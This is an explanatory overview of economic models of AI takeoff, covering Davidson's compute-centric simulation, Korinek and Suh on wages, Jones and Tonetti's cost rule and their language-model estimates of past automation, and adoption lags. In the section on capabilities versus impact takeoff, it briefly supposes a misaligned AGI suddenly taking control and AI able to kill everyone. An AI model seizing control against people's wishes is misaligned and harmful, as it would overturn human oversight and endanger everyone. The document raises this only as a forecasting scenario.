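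The critic compared Davidson's curve with the alternative in two scenarios. In one, larger language models are enough for 20 percent of tasks, but the hardest tasks need enormous amounts of trial-and-error training, which raises the training compute required for full automation to 10^39 FLOP. Under Davidson's curve, the wake-up and the 20 percent milestone then come earlier, and takeoff lasts about 8.6 years. Under the alternative curve, the early milestones don't move, and takeoff lasts 11 years.

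In the other scenario, the gap is almost zero. AI reaches 20 percent at 10^32 FLOP, and then a technique similar to having a model reason step by step takes it to 100 percent with hardly any more compute. Davidson's formula then puts the whole curve at about 10^32, so reaching 5 percent takes 27 times as much compute as in his best guess. Investors wake up three years later than in that best guess, AGI arrives a little over a year earlier, and takeoff lasts just over nine months. The alternative curve doesn't change when investors wake up, but it brings AGI forward by 3.4 years and makes takeoff only about a month longer than on Davidson's curve.

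Davidson replies that if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they are probably bunched together below it too. This is reasonable when the gap changes for a general reason, such as evidence that most kinds of work are about equally hard for AI. It does not help in the first story, where the new information concerns only the hardest tasks. The alternative curve is also odd, because the 50 percent point stays about 2.3 orders of magnitude below the top however wide the gap becomes. With a gap of seven, AI needs 4.7 orders of magnitude to get from 20 to 50 percent of tasks, but only 2.3 to get from 50 to 100 percent.

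Neither curve comes from data on actual tasks. When the critic changed the alternative curve to match Davidson's stated view of the range from 1 to 20 percent, AGI arrived a little over two years earlier in the model.

### Tasks with and without a maximum difficulty

Both curves end at 100 percent because Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for AGI even with 2020 algorithms. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Cotra's framework leaves some probability that no amount would have been enough. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out what each possibility would mean for wages.

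They also rank tasks by compute, but they use the compute a machine needs to perform a task, while Davidson uses the compute needed to train an AI to do it. People can do every task, but machines can do only those up to an "automation index". The index grows at a constant percentage rate, so AI never speeds up its own progress the way it does in Davidson's simulation.

Korinek and Suh treat tasks as extremely small and unchanging, and argue that new jobs only recombine old tasks. For instance, writing prompts for an AI involves deciding what you want, typing, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before such AI existed. If tasks really are this basic, this approach would solve the problem that new tasks pose for Davidson's fixed list.

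If the distribution of tasks is bounded, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing power, there is a most demanding task, and automation reaches 100 percent of tasks at a definite date. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of this case, each tenfold increase in the index automates the same share of tasks, whereas on Davidson's curve later increases automate a larger share.

The alternative is a distribution with a thick tail, meaning that some tasks are far more demanding than others and there is no maximum. Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, in which

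share of tasks left to people = (automation index)^(−λ)

where the index starts at 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the index leaves people with 10 percent of tasks, and another hundredfold increase leaves them with 1 percent. The share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A smaller λ makes the tail thicker. If the index grows at a rate g, the automation rate, meaning the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, is λ × g.

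Wages depend on whether labour is scarcer than capital. Suppose the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and spreads the capital evenly over the automated tasks and the labour evenly over the rest. When machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 percent, each automated task gets as much capital as each remaining task gets labour. Beyond that point there is more labour than the remaining tasks need, so some people work alongside machines on automated tasks, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital and a σ of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, even though people are still needed for some tasks.

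Investment can prevent the fall in wages by making labour scarce again. With 99 units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold rises from 91 to 99 percent. But if the distribution is bounded, automation eventually reaches 100 percent, and Korinek and Suh prove that wages then fall to the return on capital however much people save.

With a thick tail, the outcome depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, σ is 0.5 and an economy run entirely by machines would grow by 18 percent a year. Up to an automation rate of 9 percent, wages grow in the long run at twice the automation rate, so faster automation helps workers. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. They grow by 12 percent a year at an automation rate of 12 percent, and by 2 percent a year at a rate of 17 percent. Above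 18 percent, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

- With a thick tail and an automation rate of 1 percent, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the end.
- If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
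- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse at first, but capital catches up after about nine years and they start to rise again.

A tail of tasks could also stay with humans because societies insist on human judges, priests or lawmakers even when machines could do the work. Korinek and Suh find that enough jobs of this kind would keep wages growing.

These results show that the hardest tasks matter a lot, but the exact thresholds are less certain. The figures of 9 and 18 percent come from assuming that each unit of capital in a fully automated economy produces 0.5 units of output a year, or 0.4 after wear and tear. If it produced 0.3 units before wear and tear, the thresholds would fall to 4 and 8 percent, and much slower automation would push wages down.

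## What AI could automate versus what it does automate

Even if an AI can check invoices, a company may still pay people to do it. Four conditions have to hold before the company hands the work over:

- The AI is capable of checking invoices.
- Running the AI costs less than paying a person.
- There are enough chips to run the AI on all the invoices.
- The company has reorganised its records and working practices so that the AI can read the invoices and somebody acts on the results.

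Models differ in which conditions for automation they include. Davidson's curve, which links training compute to the share of tasks AI can perform, covers only capability. Task-based growth models combine capability and cost in a single rule, treat a shortage of hardware as a high price, and usually leave out reorganisation.

### The cost rule

In these growth models, firms give each task to whichever of people or machines can do it more cheaply. Jones and Tonetti write the rule as a comparison between two ratios. A firm uses a machine for a task when

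machine productivity / cost of capital ≥ labour productivity / wage

Productivity here is how much of the task a machine or person does in an hour, and the cost of capital is what an hour of the machine costs. Each side of the rule is therefore the amount of work a dollar buys.

For example, suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 20 invoices in that time, while an AI uses $10 of computing an hour and checks five. The clerk is cheaper per invoice, but a change in wages or in the price of computing can reverse this.

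| Situation | Clerk's cost per invoice | AI's cost per invoice | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 / 20 = $1.50 | $10 / 5 = $2.00 | Clerk |
| The wage rises to $44 | $44 / 20 = $2.20 | $10 / 5 = $2.00 | AI |
| Computing falls to $6 an hour | $30 / 20 = $1.50 | $6 / 5 = $1.20 | AI |
| Computing falls to $6 and the clerk learns to check 30 an hour | $30 / 30 = $1.00 | $6 / 5 = $1.20 | Clerk |

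The AI can be cheaper to use than the clerk even though it checks only a quarter as many invoices an hour. An AI that works faster than people may also go unused where wages are low. Automation elsewhere in the economy can raise the clerk's wage by making the work that people still do more valuable, and this brings the firm closer to using the AI for invoices.

The rule does not need a separate test of capability. A machine that cannot do a task has a productivity of zero, so the rule never assigns it the task. Scarce hardware raises the cost of capital. If companies want more chips than exist, the price of computing rises until some companies go back to using clerks. The *Takeoff speeds report* mentions that demand for chips could push prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks never return to people. This is plausible for the periods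 of a decade or more that they study, but less so from one year to the next.

The rule also leaves out one-off costs. Suppose it costs $60,000 to connect the AI to a company's accounts, and each invoice then costs 30 cents less to check. The company has to check 200,000 invoices to recover the $60,000. A clerk who works 2,000 hours a year checks 40,000, so a company with one clerk would need five years, while a company with 20 clerks would need three months. Two companies with the same wages and the same AI could therefore automate years apart.

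### Why switching adds nothing to productivity at first

Suppose the price of computing falls gradually from $10 an hour. When it reaches $7.50, the AI costs $1.50 per invoice, the same as the clerk, so the company would save nothing by switching then.

Jones and Tonetti prove that the same is true of the whole economy if costs change smoothly. Every task switches at the moment when people and machines cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for.)

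The gains come after the switch to AI, because machines improve faster than people. If computing gets 20 percent cheaper each year, the AI checks an invoice for about 77 cents three years later. A clerk whose speed had improved by 1 percent a year would still cost about $1.46 per invoice.

For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti derive

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

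The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any growth from other sources. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, productivity grew 1.2 percent a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline was at most about −0.1 percent a year. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people, since −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.7 is about 1.2.

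How much automation contributes to growth depends on whether later gains are counted. Switching a task from people to machines adds nothing at the moment of the switch. But Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They compare this to asking how much new companies contribute to growth. Apple and Google added very little in their first year, but an enormous amount if everything they did later is included.

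The result of zero depends on costs changing smoothly. If an AI that can check invoices for 30 cents suddenly becomes available, the company saves $1.20 on each one from the first day. A company that takes years to reorganise also gets a sudden gain when it switches, because the AI has become much cheaper in the meantime, but it has missed the savings it could have made by switching earlier.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

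Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses cost savings to estimate how much AI will add to productivity. He first circulated the calculation in 2024. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics according to which

rise in productivity = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving in those tasks

The forum essay *contra acemoglu on ai* traces Acemoglu's figure for the share of GDP affected by AI to two studies. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 20 percent of tasks were "exposed" to AI, and Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that automation would be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent. If AI cuts the cost of the affected tasks by 15 percent, for example, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent in total. Jones and Tonetti summarise Acemoglu's result as less than 0.1 percentage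 points of extra growth a year over the next decade.

The estimate excludes more than three quarters of the exposed tasks because automating them would cost too much, so it depends heavily on the 23 percent figure. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images. A company using computer vision to inspect its products may need cameras and a system trained on its own images, and a small company may never recover the expense. A general language model can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each one, so the share of tasks that are profitable to automate could be much higher. Both inputs also date from when AI could do much less than it can now.

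Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in 2024 by questioning some of Acemoglu's choices of evidence. According to Jones and Tonetti, they calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 7 percent over ten years. Even if AI did the affected 4.6 percent of work for free, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of only 4.6 percent, so it can produce a 7 percent gain only if AI affects a larger share of the economy.

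*contra acemoglu on ai* objects more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Faster research is an obvious example. In Davidson's simulation, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but a calculation based on cost savings in a fixed set of tasks leaves out this feedback.

Measured savings also depend on when they are measured. Jones and Tonetti point out that when researchers compare a company that has automated with one that has not, the difference includes all the improvement in the machines since the time when the two methods cost the same. A study done soon after that time will find small savings, and the same study a few years later will find larger ones. Savings measured in the early 2020s may therefore be a poor guide to savings later in the decade.

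### How the Full Takeoff Model handles the four conditions

In Davidson's simulation, AI takes over a task once it is capable enough and there are enough chips to run it. Cost matters much less than in the growth models, because Davidson expects AI to be cheap to run.

The simulation checks whether there are enough chips to automate a task by comparing the value of people's time in that task with its value in other work. As AI does more of the task, the people still doing it add less value. The simulation counts the task as automated once all of them would add more value in other work.

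Chips rarely delay automation in the simulation, but Davidson thinks that if AGI needed less than about 10^28 FLOP, the world might not have enough chips to run the number of copies it would take to speed up research much. (In Epoch AI's *GATE*, training AI and running it compete for the same computing.)

Spare chips can also make up for limited capability. An AI can generate many answers to a question and submit the best one. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to maths problems and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that letting AI think for longer could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Including this effect in the simulation makes full automation arrive about five years sooner.

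The model accounts for reorganisation only through the word "readily", which excludes tasks that would take firms more than a year to hand over to AI. In the simulation, output and research speed up as soon as AI can readily do a task and there are enough chips, with no delay for firms to reorganise. In the median simulation, world output is doubling every 2.4 years two years before full automation. Davidson says the missing delays strongly suggest such growth rates are too high.

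In the model, when AI automates 20 percent of tasks, the people who did them immediately start on the remaining 80 percent, and nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. This assumption is reasonable if AI takes over part of a job. A programmer who no longer has to write tests can spend more time on the rest of the program. But if AI took over all of trucking, drivers would have to find new work and perhaps train for it.

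Davidson thinks these delays would affect the general economy more than AI research and chip production. Those two industries mostly do not deal with the public, so he expects less regulation and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. Because faster research shortens takeoff most in his simulation, he makes only a moderate correction and expects takeoff to last about 30 percent longer than the simulations suggest. The correction accounts for delays in using AI for research, delays in moving workers, and work the model leaves out, such as gathering data.

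### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson uses "capabilities takeoff" for how fast AI's abilities improve around AGI, and "impact takeoff" for how fast its effects on the world grow. His interval from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks measures capabilities takeoff. For impact takeoff, the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests an interval that starts when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output and ends with a change as large as the industrial revolution, such as economic growth about ten times faster than before.

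A delay in using AI does not by itself make impact takeoff slower than capabilities takeoff. Suppose AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033. If firms always took five years to adopt it, actual automation would rise from 20 percent in 2035 to 100 percent in 2038, which is also three years. If they took six years for the early tasks but only four for the last ones, the same change would take one year, from 2036 to 2037. If they took two years for the early tasks and twelve for the last ones, it would take 13 years. (This leaves out the effect on research. If AI companies were slow to use their own AI, full capability would also arrive later than 2033.)

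Delays might get shorter because a more capable AI can work with a company's existing records or do the reorganising itself. In an extreme case, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with people's, suddenly takes control. Delays might instead get longer if the last tasks left to automate are ones that customers or regulators particularly want people to do.

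Davidson expects impact takeoff to be slower overall, but thinks most of the impact might come suddenly once AI is well beyond human ability. He also expects AI to become dangerous sooner after its first large economic effects than his simulation predicts. AI might be able to kill everyone before it actually adds $10 trillion a year to the economy.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines impact takeoff separately for each domain because the obstacles differ between domains. For example, a shortage of physical equipment might slow technological progress without preventing whoever controls AGI from gaining a large military advantage.

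The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed measuring impact by how quickly world output doubles. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This measure uses the ratio between one doubling time and the next, so it doesn't require choosing a particular growth rate as the starting point. If output doubled in 24 years, then in 8, 2 and 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. By his calculation from historical estimates, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since then have had ratios below 2. His best guess is that the transition to advanced AI will include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4.

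### Falling machine costs and adoption lags

In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Latham-Proença (2026) uses the cost rule to estimate how far some economies will lag behind others. In the note's model, tasks vary in difficulty, and the cost of using a machine for any task falls by the same percentage every year. If most tasks are moderately difficult, automation follows an S-curve, in which machines take over few tasks at first, then many, and then the few that are left.

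Two economies can face the same falling costs and still automate at different times. Suppose checking an invoice by hand costs $1.50 in a rich country and 30 cents in a poor one. Unreliable electricity and expensive loans also double the cost of using AI in the poor country. Labour is five times cheaper there and AI twice as expensive, so the comparison is ten times less favourable to AI. The time this takes to overcome is

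lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If costs halve every three years, a tenfold cost disadvantage delays automation by about 10 years, because a tenfold drop takes about 3.3 halvings. The same arithmetic could apply to companies within one country. If disorganised records make AI four times as expensive for one company as for its competitors, that company automates six years later.

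Latham-Proença assumes that the transition takes 15 years in the leading economies. AI research and industries that mainly use software might change within a few years, while factories, power supplies, logistics, regulation and company organisation take roughly another decade. The 15-year figure is a judgement, and the accompanying calculator shows results for anything from 5 to 30 years. AI's abilities are improving much faster. Latham-Proença cites measurements by the evaluator METR in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

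In the model, if machine costs fell twice as quickly, the transition and the lag would both be half as long. Latham-Proença therefore considers a very fast transition combined with a very long lag hard to justify.

The main historical evidence comes from a 2018 study by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet arrived in fast-adopting countries about three years after its invention and in slow-adopting ones after nine. The figures were 11 and 17 years for personal computers, and 11 and 19 for mobile phones, so slow adopters were six to eight years behind fast ones. Once a technology had arrived, countries outside the West used it on average 47 percent as intensively as Western countries. Latham-Proença adds a few years to account for this lower use and estimates a lag of 10 years.

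Such a lag is very expensive when growth is rapid. In the note's central scenario, full automation raises annual growth by 16 percentage points. A developing country that gets this boost ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay.

Ordinary profits drove the adoption of phones and computers, and far larger returns from AI could make companies adopt it faster. But higher returns will not help much if the obstacle is a shortage of electricity, skilled workers or machines. Some differences in adoption may also be permanent. If a country never uses AI as intensively as others, its lower level of automation cannot be modeled as a delay.

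### Building the rest of the hardware

Automating physical work takes robots, factories and power plants as well as chips. An input-output model published in 2026, which tracks what each of 71 US industries buys from the others, gives a rough estimate of how long they would take to build. It assumes that AI and robots are already able to replace every worker, that every industry keeps its present techniques, and that people consume as much as they do today.

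The economy cannot immediately grow at its maximum rate because it produces too few capital goods. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production grows more slowly because power plants require a lot of capital and the energy industry is already large. Energy production takes about four years to double if equipment runs for as many hours as it does now, or 2.4 years if all equipment runs day and night.

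These figures assume that new factories and power plants start working immediately. If they take six months to build and people save half of what the economy produces, the first doubling of energy takes 4.3 years even with equipment running around the clock. The second takes 2.3 years, because by then much more of the economy is producing machinery and materials.

Saving more than about 70 percent makes almost no difference, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster. The first doubling could take longer if investors hesitate or builders still have to learn how to use robots. It could also be quicker, since the economy may have started producing more robots and machinery before AI can replace every worker.

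## Estimating the share of tasks already automated

Forecasting how β will rise requires an estimate of its current value. In the Full Takeoff Model, this starting share determines where today's AI sits on the curve linking training compute to tasks, and therefore how much more compute full automation would take. *GATE* also requires a starting share. In the task-based growth models, the starting share determines how much work people have left. If machines do 1 percent of all tasks, automating another percentage point removes about 1 percent of the tasks people still do, but if machines already do 81 percent, it removes over 5 percent.

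Davidson thought AI could automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks in 2023, while Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in US private business that year. These published estimates are compatible because they measure different things, but the evidence for each is thin.

### AI revenue as a measure

Davidson estimated the share of cognitive tasks already automated by comparing the size of the AI market with total wages worldwide, rather than by going through tasks one by one. Estimates of the market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. With world output at about $100 trillion, 20 percent of cognitive tasks are valued at $10 trillion a year, so 1 percent is valued at $0.5 trillion. By this measure, AI was doing between 0.02 and 0.2 percent of cognitive tasks.

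If world output has grown by 3 percent a year since 2023, it is now about $109 trillion, and under the rule 1 percent of cognitive tasks is worth about $550 billion a year. Each $100 billion of annual AI revenue then represents about 0.18 percent of tasks, and AI companies would have to sell about $3.3 trillion a year to reach 6 percent.

However, revenue can be far lower than the value of the work. If a company pays 30 cents for an AI to check an invoice that used to cost $1.50 in wages, AI revenue is only a fifth of the wages replaced. At that ratio, $100 billion of revenue would represent about 0.9 percent of tasks instead of 0.18 percent. Davidson acknowledges that AI may add more to output than its market size suggests. Revenue also depends on how much customers already use AI, while his definition includes any task that AI could readily take over. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he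 calls economic measures lagging indicators of AI's capabilities.

Other errors make the estimate too high. Some people pay for AI as entertainment or companionship, which doesn't replace anyone's paid work. And if a software firm buys access to an AI model and sells a product built on it, adding the firm's sales to the model developer's counts some of the revenue twice.

The later update of Davidson's simulation judges AI's abilities directly, but only for AI research. Its central estimate for the best systems of late 2024 is 2.5 percent of research tasks, within a range of 1 to 10 percent. Part of the evidence is that those systems scored about as well on METR's research engineering problems as human researchers who had four hours. Turning that score into a percentage of all research tasks is still a guess. In the update's central scenario, the share reaches about 10 percent by the end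 of 2025 and 20 percent by the end of 2026. These projections are much higher than those of the original simulation, which with its default settings reaches 1 percent of cognitive tasks only in about 2029.

### Discarding simulations that automate too much too early

Davidson uses the estimate of "less than 1 percent" to decide which simulations to keep, rather than as an input to the model. His main results come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Some combinations of inputs imply that AI was already doing a large share of the world's work, so he discards those runs.

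For example, suppose that in one draw AGI needs 10^30 FLOP and the effective FLOP gap is five orders of magnitude. AI can then do 20 percent of cognitive tasks at 10^25 FLOP and 10 percent at a little under 10^24. The largest training run of mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so AI would already have been able to do about 15 percent of cognitive tasks.

When a random draw of the inputs implies that AI can already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy, or more than 5 percent of research and development, Davidson redraws all of them except the training requirement for AGI until this is no longer the case. Cotra's estimates of that requirement already give less weight to low values because nobody seemed close to building transformative AI, so redrawing it would count the same evidence twice.

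Meeting the 1 percent limit therefore mostly requires a narrower gap. Under the formula for Davidson's curve, an AGI requirement of 10^30 FLOP is compatible with the limit only if the gap is below about 3.8 orders of magnitude. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, the gap can be as large as 7.8 orders of magnitude, so the limit rules out almost no values. Because the limit excludes only draws that combine a low requirement with a wide gap, the median gap falls modestly, from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. This shortens the typical takeoff from about five years to about four.

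The 1 percent limit is strict given how weak the revenue evidence is. If AI companies earned $100 billion in 2023 by charging a tenth of the wages they replaced, AI was already doing 2 percent of cognitive tasks, and Davidson's procedure would have thrown out the accurate simulations.

More recent evidence also supports a minimum share, which has the opposite effect on the gap from a maximum. The update puts the systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP. If AI at that level could do at least 1 percent of tasks in the whole economy, and AGI still needed 10^36 FLOP, the gap would have to be at least six orders of magnitude. The update avoids this conclusion by lowering the requirement for AGI.

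### Did investors wait for 6 percent?

The starting share also determines when investment accelerates in Davidson's simulation, because investors "wake up" only when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Under his rule, those tasks are worth $3 trillion a year, at least 30 times AI's revenue when he wrote.

Epoch AI estimates that AI companies were already increasing their spending on the largest training runs about 2.5-fold a year, while Davidson's assumptions imply growth of 2.6-fold to 3.8-fold for the years just after wake-up. The range is wide because he describes one component as tripling every year but gives its growth rate as 72 percent, which is closer to doubling. Effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, compared with the fivefold he expected after wake-up, though most of that difference comes from better algorithms.

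Spending was therefore growing at nearly the post-wake-up rate when the share of tasks automated, as estimated from revenue, was at most 0.2 percent. Even if AI companies charged only a tenth of the wages they replaced, the share would have been no more than 2 percent, still below the 6 percent threshold. Investors seem to have paid for what they expected AI to do later. This evidence covers only training runs, and hardware research may have responded more slowly.

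An early wake-up makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can also make takeoff longer. In Davidson's rough calculation, which leaves out any speedup from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the largest training run's fraction of the world's chips is rising, and by 0.4 once that fraction reaches its cap. If the fraction reaches its cap before AI can automate 20 percent of tasks, all the remaining growth needed for AGI will come at the slower rate.

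### Asking a language model what machines did

Jones and Tonetti needed a history of automation going back to 1950. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry but decided to use Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in which a language model searches the web and compiles a report.

In the first of two steps, the tool lists tasks that are essential to an industry. For motor vehicles, Jones and Tonetti instruct it to list 100 tasks, such as engine assembly and windshield installation, and they print these instructions in an appendix. People must be able to do each task in principle, and car makers must have needed it in 1950 as well as today. The list should include tasks that machines have completely taken over, such as exterior painting. The tool should rely on empirical sources about the industry and avoid economists' theories of growth.

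In the second step, the model estimates how far each task on the list was automated at ten-year intervals from 1957 to 2017. "Automated" means done without human involvement, and the model can give a percentage if machines did only part of the task. Jones and Tonetti then average the estimates across tasks, weighting each task equally.

The table shows their estimates for US private business. The automation rates are calculated from the shares, and the last column is the fraction of income that went to capital.

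| Year | Tasks done by machines | Tasks left to people | Automation rate since the previous date | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | – | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 1.6% a year | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 1.9% a year | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 1.7% a year | 42% |

Between 1950 and 2000, the automated share of tasks more than doubled while the capital share barely moved. Aghion and colleagues' model allows this when tasks are complements. The automated share differs a lot between industries. In recent years, machines did about half the tasks in retail trade and more than 85 percent in computers and electronics.

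*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that 2 percent of tasks are automated every year. This must mean 2 percent of the tasks people still do, because if machines had taken over 2 percent of all tasks every year since 1950, people would have had none left by about 1984.

### How reliable are the answers?

Jones and Tonetti open their January 2026 draft with a disclaimer that the use of ChatGPT is the key "weak link" in their results and that the numbers are likely to change. In the March draft, they remove the disclaimer and call the method a "heroic measurement". The four shares and the average automation rates are the same in both drafts. The 81 percent figure has no margin of error yet, but Jones and Tonetti still plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary.

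The instructions need refining. The motor vehicle instructions have the model consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, which looks like a leftover from the agriculture version. The appendix describes lists of 150 tasks covering a century, but the instructions printed there specify 100 tasks covering 75 years.

Weighting every task equally is a more basic problem. Jones and Tonetti argue that equal weights are right for their model because the productivity terms already reflect each task's importance. But equal weighting makes the result depend on how finely the language model divides the work. If the language model lists installing windshields as one task but splits painting into preparing, spraying and drying, painting counts three times as much as installing windshields.

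Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate to see how much an error in it would matter. At the halved rate, machines did about 64 percent of tasks in 2023 if the 1950 figure is right, or about 65 percent in 1950 if the 2023 figure is right.

The automation rate matters because Jones and Tonetti use it to estimate the baseline, the growth that does not depend on machines improving faster than people. Automation raises labour's productivity term by concentrating people on fewer tasks, and subtracting this effect gives an upper limit on the baseline:

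baseline ≤ growth of labour's productivity term − automation rate / (1 − σ)

This assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard. With σ at 0.3, the baseline is at most 2.3 − 1.7 / 0.7, or about −0.1 percent a year. Halving the automation rate raises the limit to 1.1 percent, in which case the baseline could account for almost all of the 1.2 percent total productivity growth.

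The January draft used a σ of 0.5, and halving the rate reduced the share of productivity growth that would have disappeared without new automation after 1950 from 134 to 45 percent. The share could exceed 100 percent because growth without new automation would have been negative. The March draft lowers σ to 0.3, which reduces the main estimate to 87 percent. At this lower σ, halving the rate weakens the result much more. The minimum amount by which machines must have improved faster than people falls from more than 3 percentage points a year to 0.1. In the software industry the minimum is negative, so machines there need not have improved faster than people.

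The March draft gives no figure for the growth lost under the halved rate. Jones and Tonetti get their conservative estimate of 57 percent by setting σ to 0.1 and keeping the full automation rate. Their conclusion that automation accounts for most past growth therefore depends on the language model's rate being roughly right.

### Working the share out from industry data

In a 2024 paper that Jones and Tonetti describe, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu estimate automation from data on an industry's output, inputs and income shares, without surveying anyone about which tasks machines do. They assume that people's productivity at each task stays constant, and that overall productivity grows only because machines take over more tasks and get better at the tasks they already do. Under these assumptions, the data are enough to calculate both changes.

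The formula for the baseline shows why this is possible. If the baseline is zero and people are equally productive at every task, all growth in labour's productivity term comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks:

automation rate = (1 − σ) × growth of labour's productivity term

For US private business, the March figures give 0.7 × 2.3, or about 1.6 percent a year, close to the language model's figure of 1.7 percent. With the January draft's σ of 0.5, the result is only 1.2 percent, so the agreement is encouraging only to readers who already think σ is near 0.3. This simplified calculation also gives only the change in β, so the level of β has to be obtained separately.

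The approach mistakenly counts every other kind of progress as automation. If people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their simulations, the estimate falls from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent. Estimates of how quickly machines improve also depend on the assumptions. Benjamin Jones and Liu find that in manufacturing, machines' average productivity at their tasks has grown little since 1960. Jones and Tonetti find that in motor vehicles, machines have improved at least 5.5 percentage points a year faster than people since 1987.

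### How 1 percent and 81 percent can both be right

| | Davidson | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2023 | Less than 1% | 81% |
| Machines | AI only | All capital, from conveyor belts to software |
| Tasks | Cognitive tasks that people did in 2020 | Physical and cognitive tasks that businesses needed in 1950 and still need |
| Weights | Pay in 2020 | Equal |
| When a task counts | AI could readily take it over | Machines actually do it |

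Threshing grain, for example, counts toward Jones and Tonetti's 81 percent because combine harvesters now do what farm workers once did by hand. But Davidson gives it almost no weight, because almost nobody was paid to thresh grain by hand in 2020. He counts only the work that earlier machines had left to people, so the share automated by AI starts near zero regardless of how much those machines had already automated.

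For a rough conversion, suppose the 19 percent of tasks that people still did in 2023 were all cognitive and equally well paid. If AI took over 1 percent of that work, Jones and Tonetti's share would rise from 81 to 81.2 percent. It would rise to 84.8 percent if AI took over Davidson's 20 percent, and to 100 percent if AI took over his 100 percent. If half of people's remaining work were instead physical, AI that did all the cognitive tasks would raise the share to only 90.5 percent.

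By this measure, Davidson's takeoff would be much faster than past automation. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines would need 13 years to take over the first 20 percent of the work people did in 2023, and about 135 years to take over 90 percent. Davidson's median forecast is that AI would go from 20 to 100 percent in about three years.

Setting AI's share of research tasks in 2024 at 2.5 percent, with no other change, moves full automation in Davidson's simulation from about 2040 to 2032. But the exact percentage matters much less than whether AI can do any of the work. The update's estimate of the compute needed for full automation is about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP if the share was 2.5 percent, and 5 × 10^32 if it was 1 percent. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, developers would cover that difference in four to five months.

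In Jones and Tonetti's framework, an error in the language model's answers would matter for much longer. If machines do 81 percent of tasks and the automation rate stays at 1.7 percent, they reach 95 percent in about 79 years. If the true figures are 64 percent and 0.85 percent a year, it takes about 230 years. (Jones and Tonetti's own projections let the rate rise over time.)

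## How much output rises when only some tasks are automated

If AI takes over half the tasks in an economy, output might rise by a third or grow eightfold. The increase depends on how much work the AI does, on what happens to the people it replaces, and on σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

### When displaced workers move to other tasks

Consider an economy with 100 equally important tasks, one worker on each, and no machines. AI takes over 50 of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the other 50. Each remaining task now has two workers, who get twice as much of it done. If the AI also does twice as much of each automated task as one person did, the economy has twice as much of everything, so output doubles. In general, if AI automates a fraction x of the tasks and does as much of each as people now do of each remaining task, output rises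 by a factor of

1 / (1 − x)

The AI has to keep up with the larger teams on the remaining tasks. If it only did what the 50 displaced workers used to do, output would rise by about 37 percent when σ is two thirds. Davidson treats 1/(1 − x) as the minimum gain, because he counts a task as automated only if AI can keep up.

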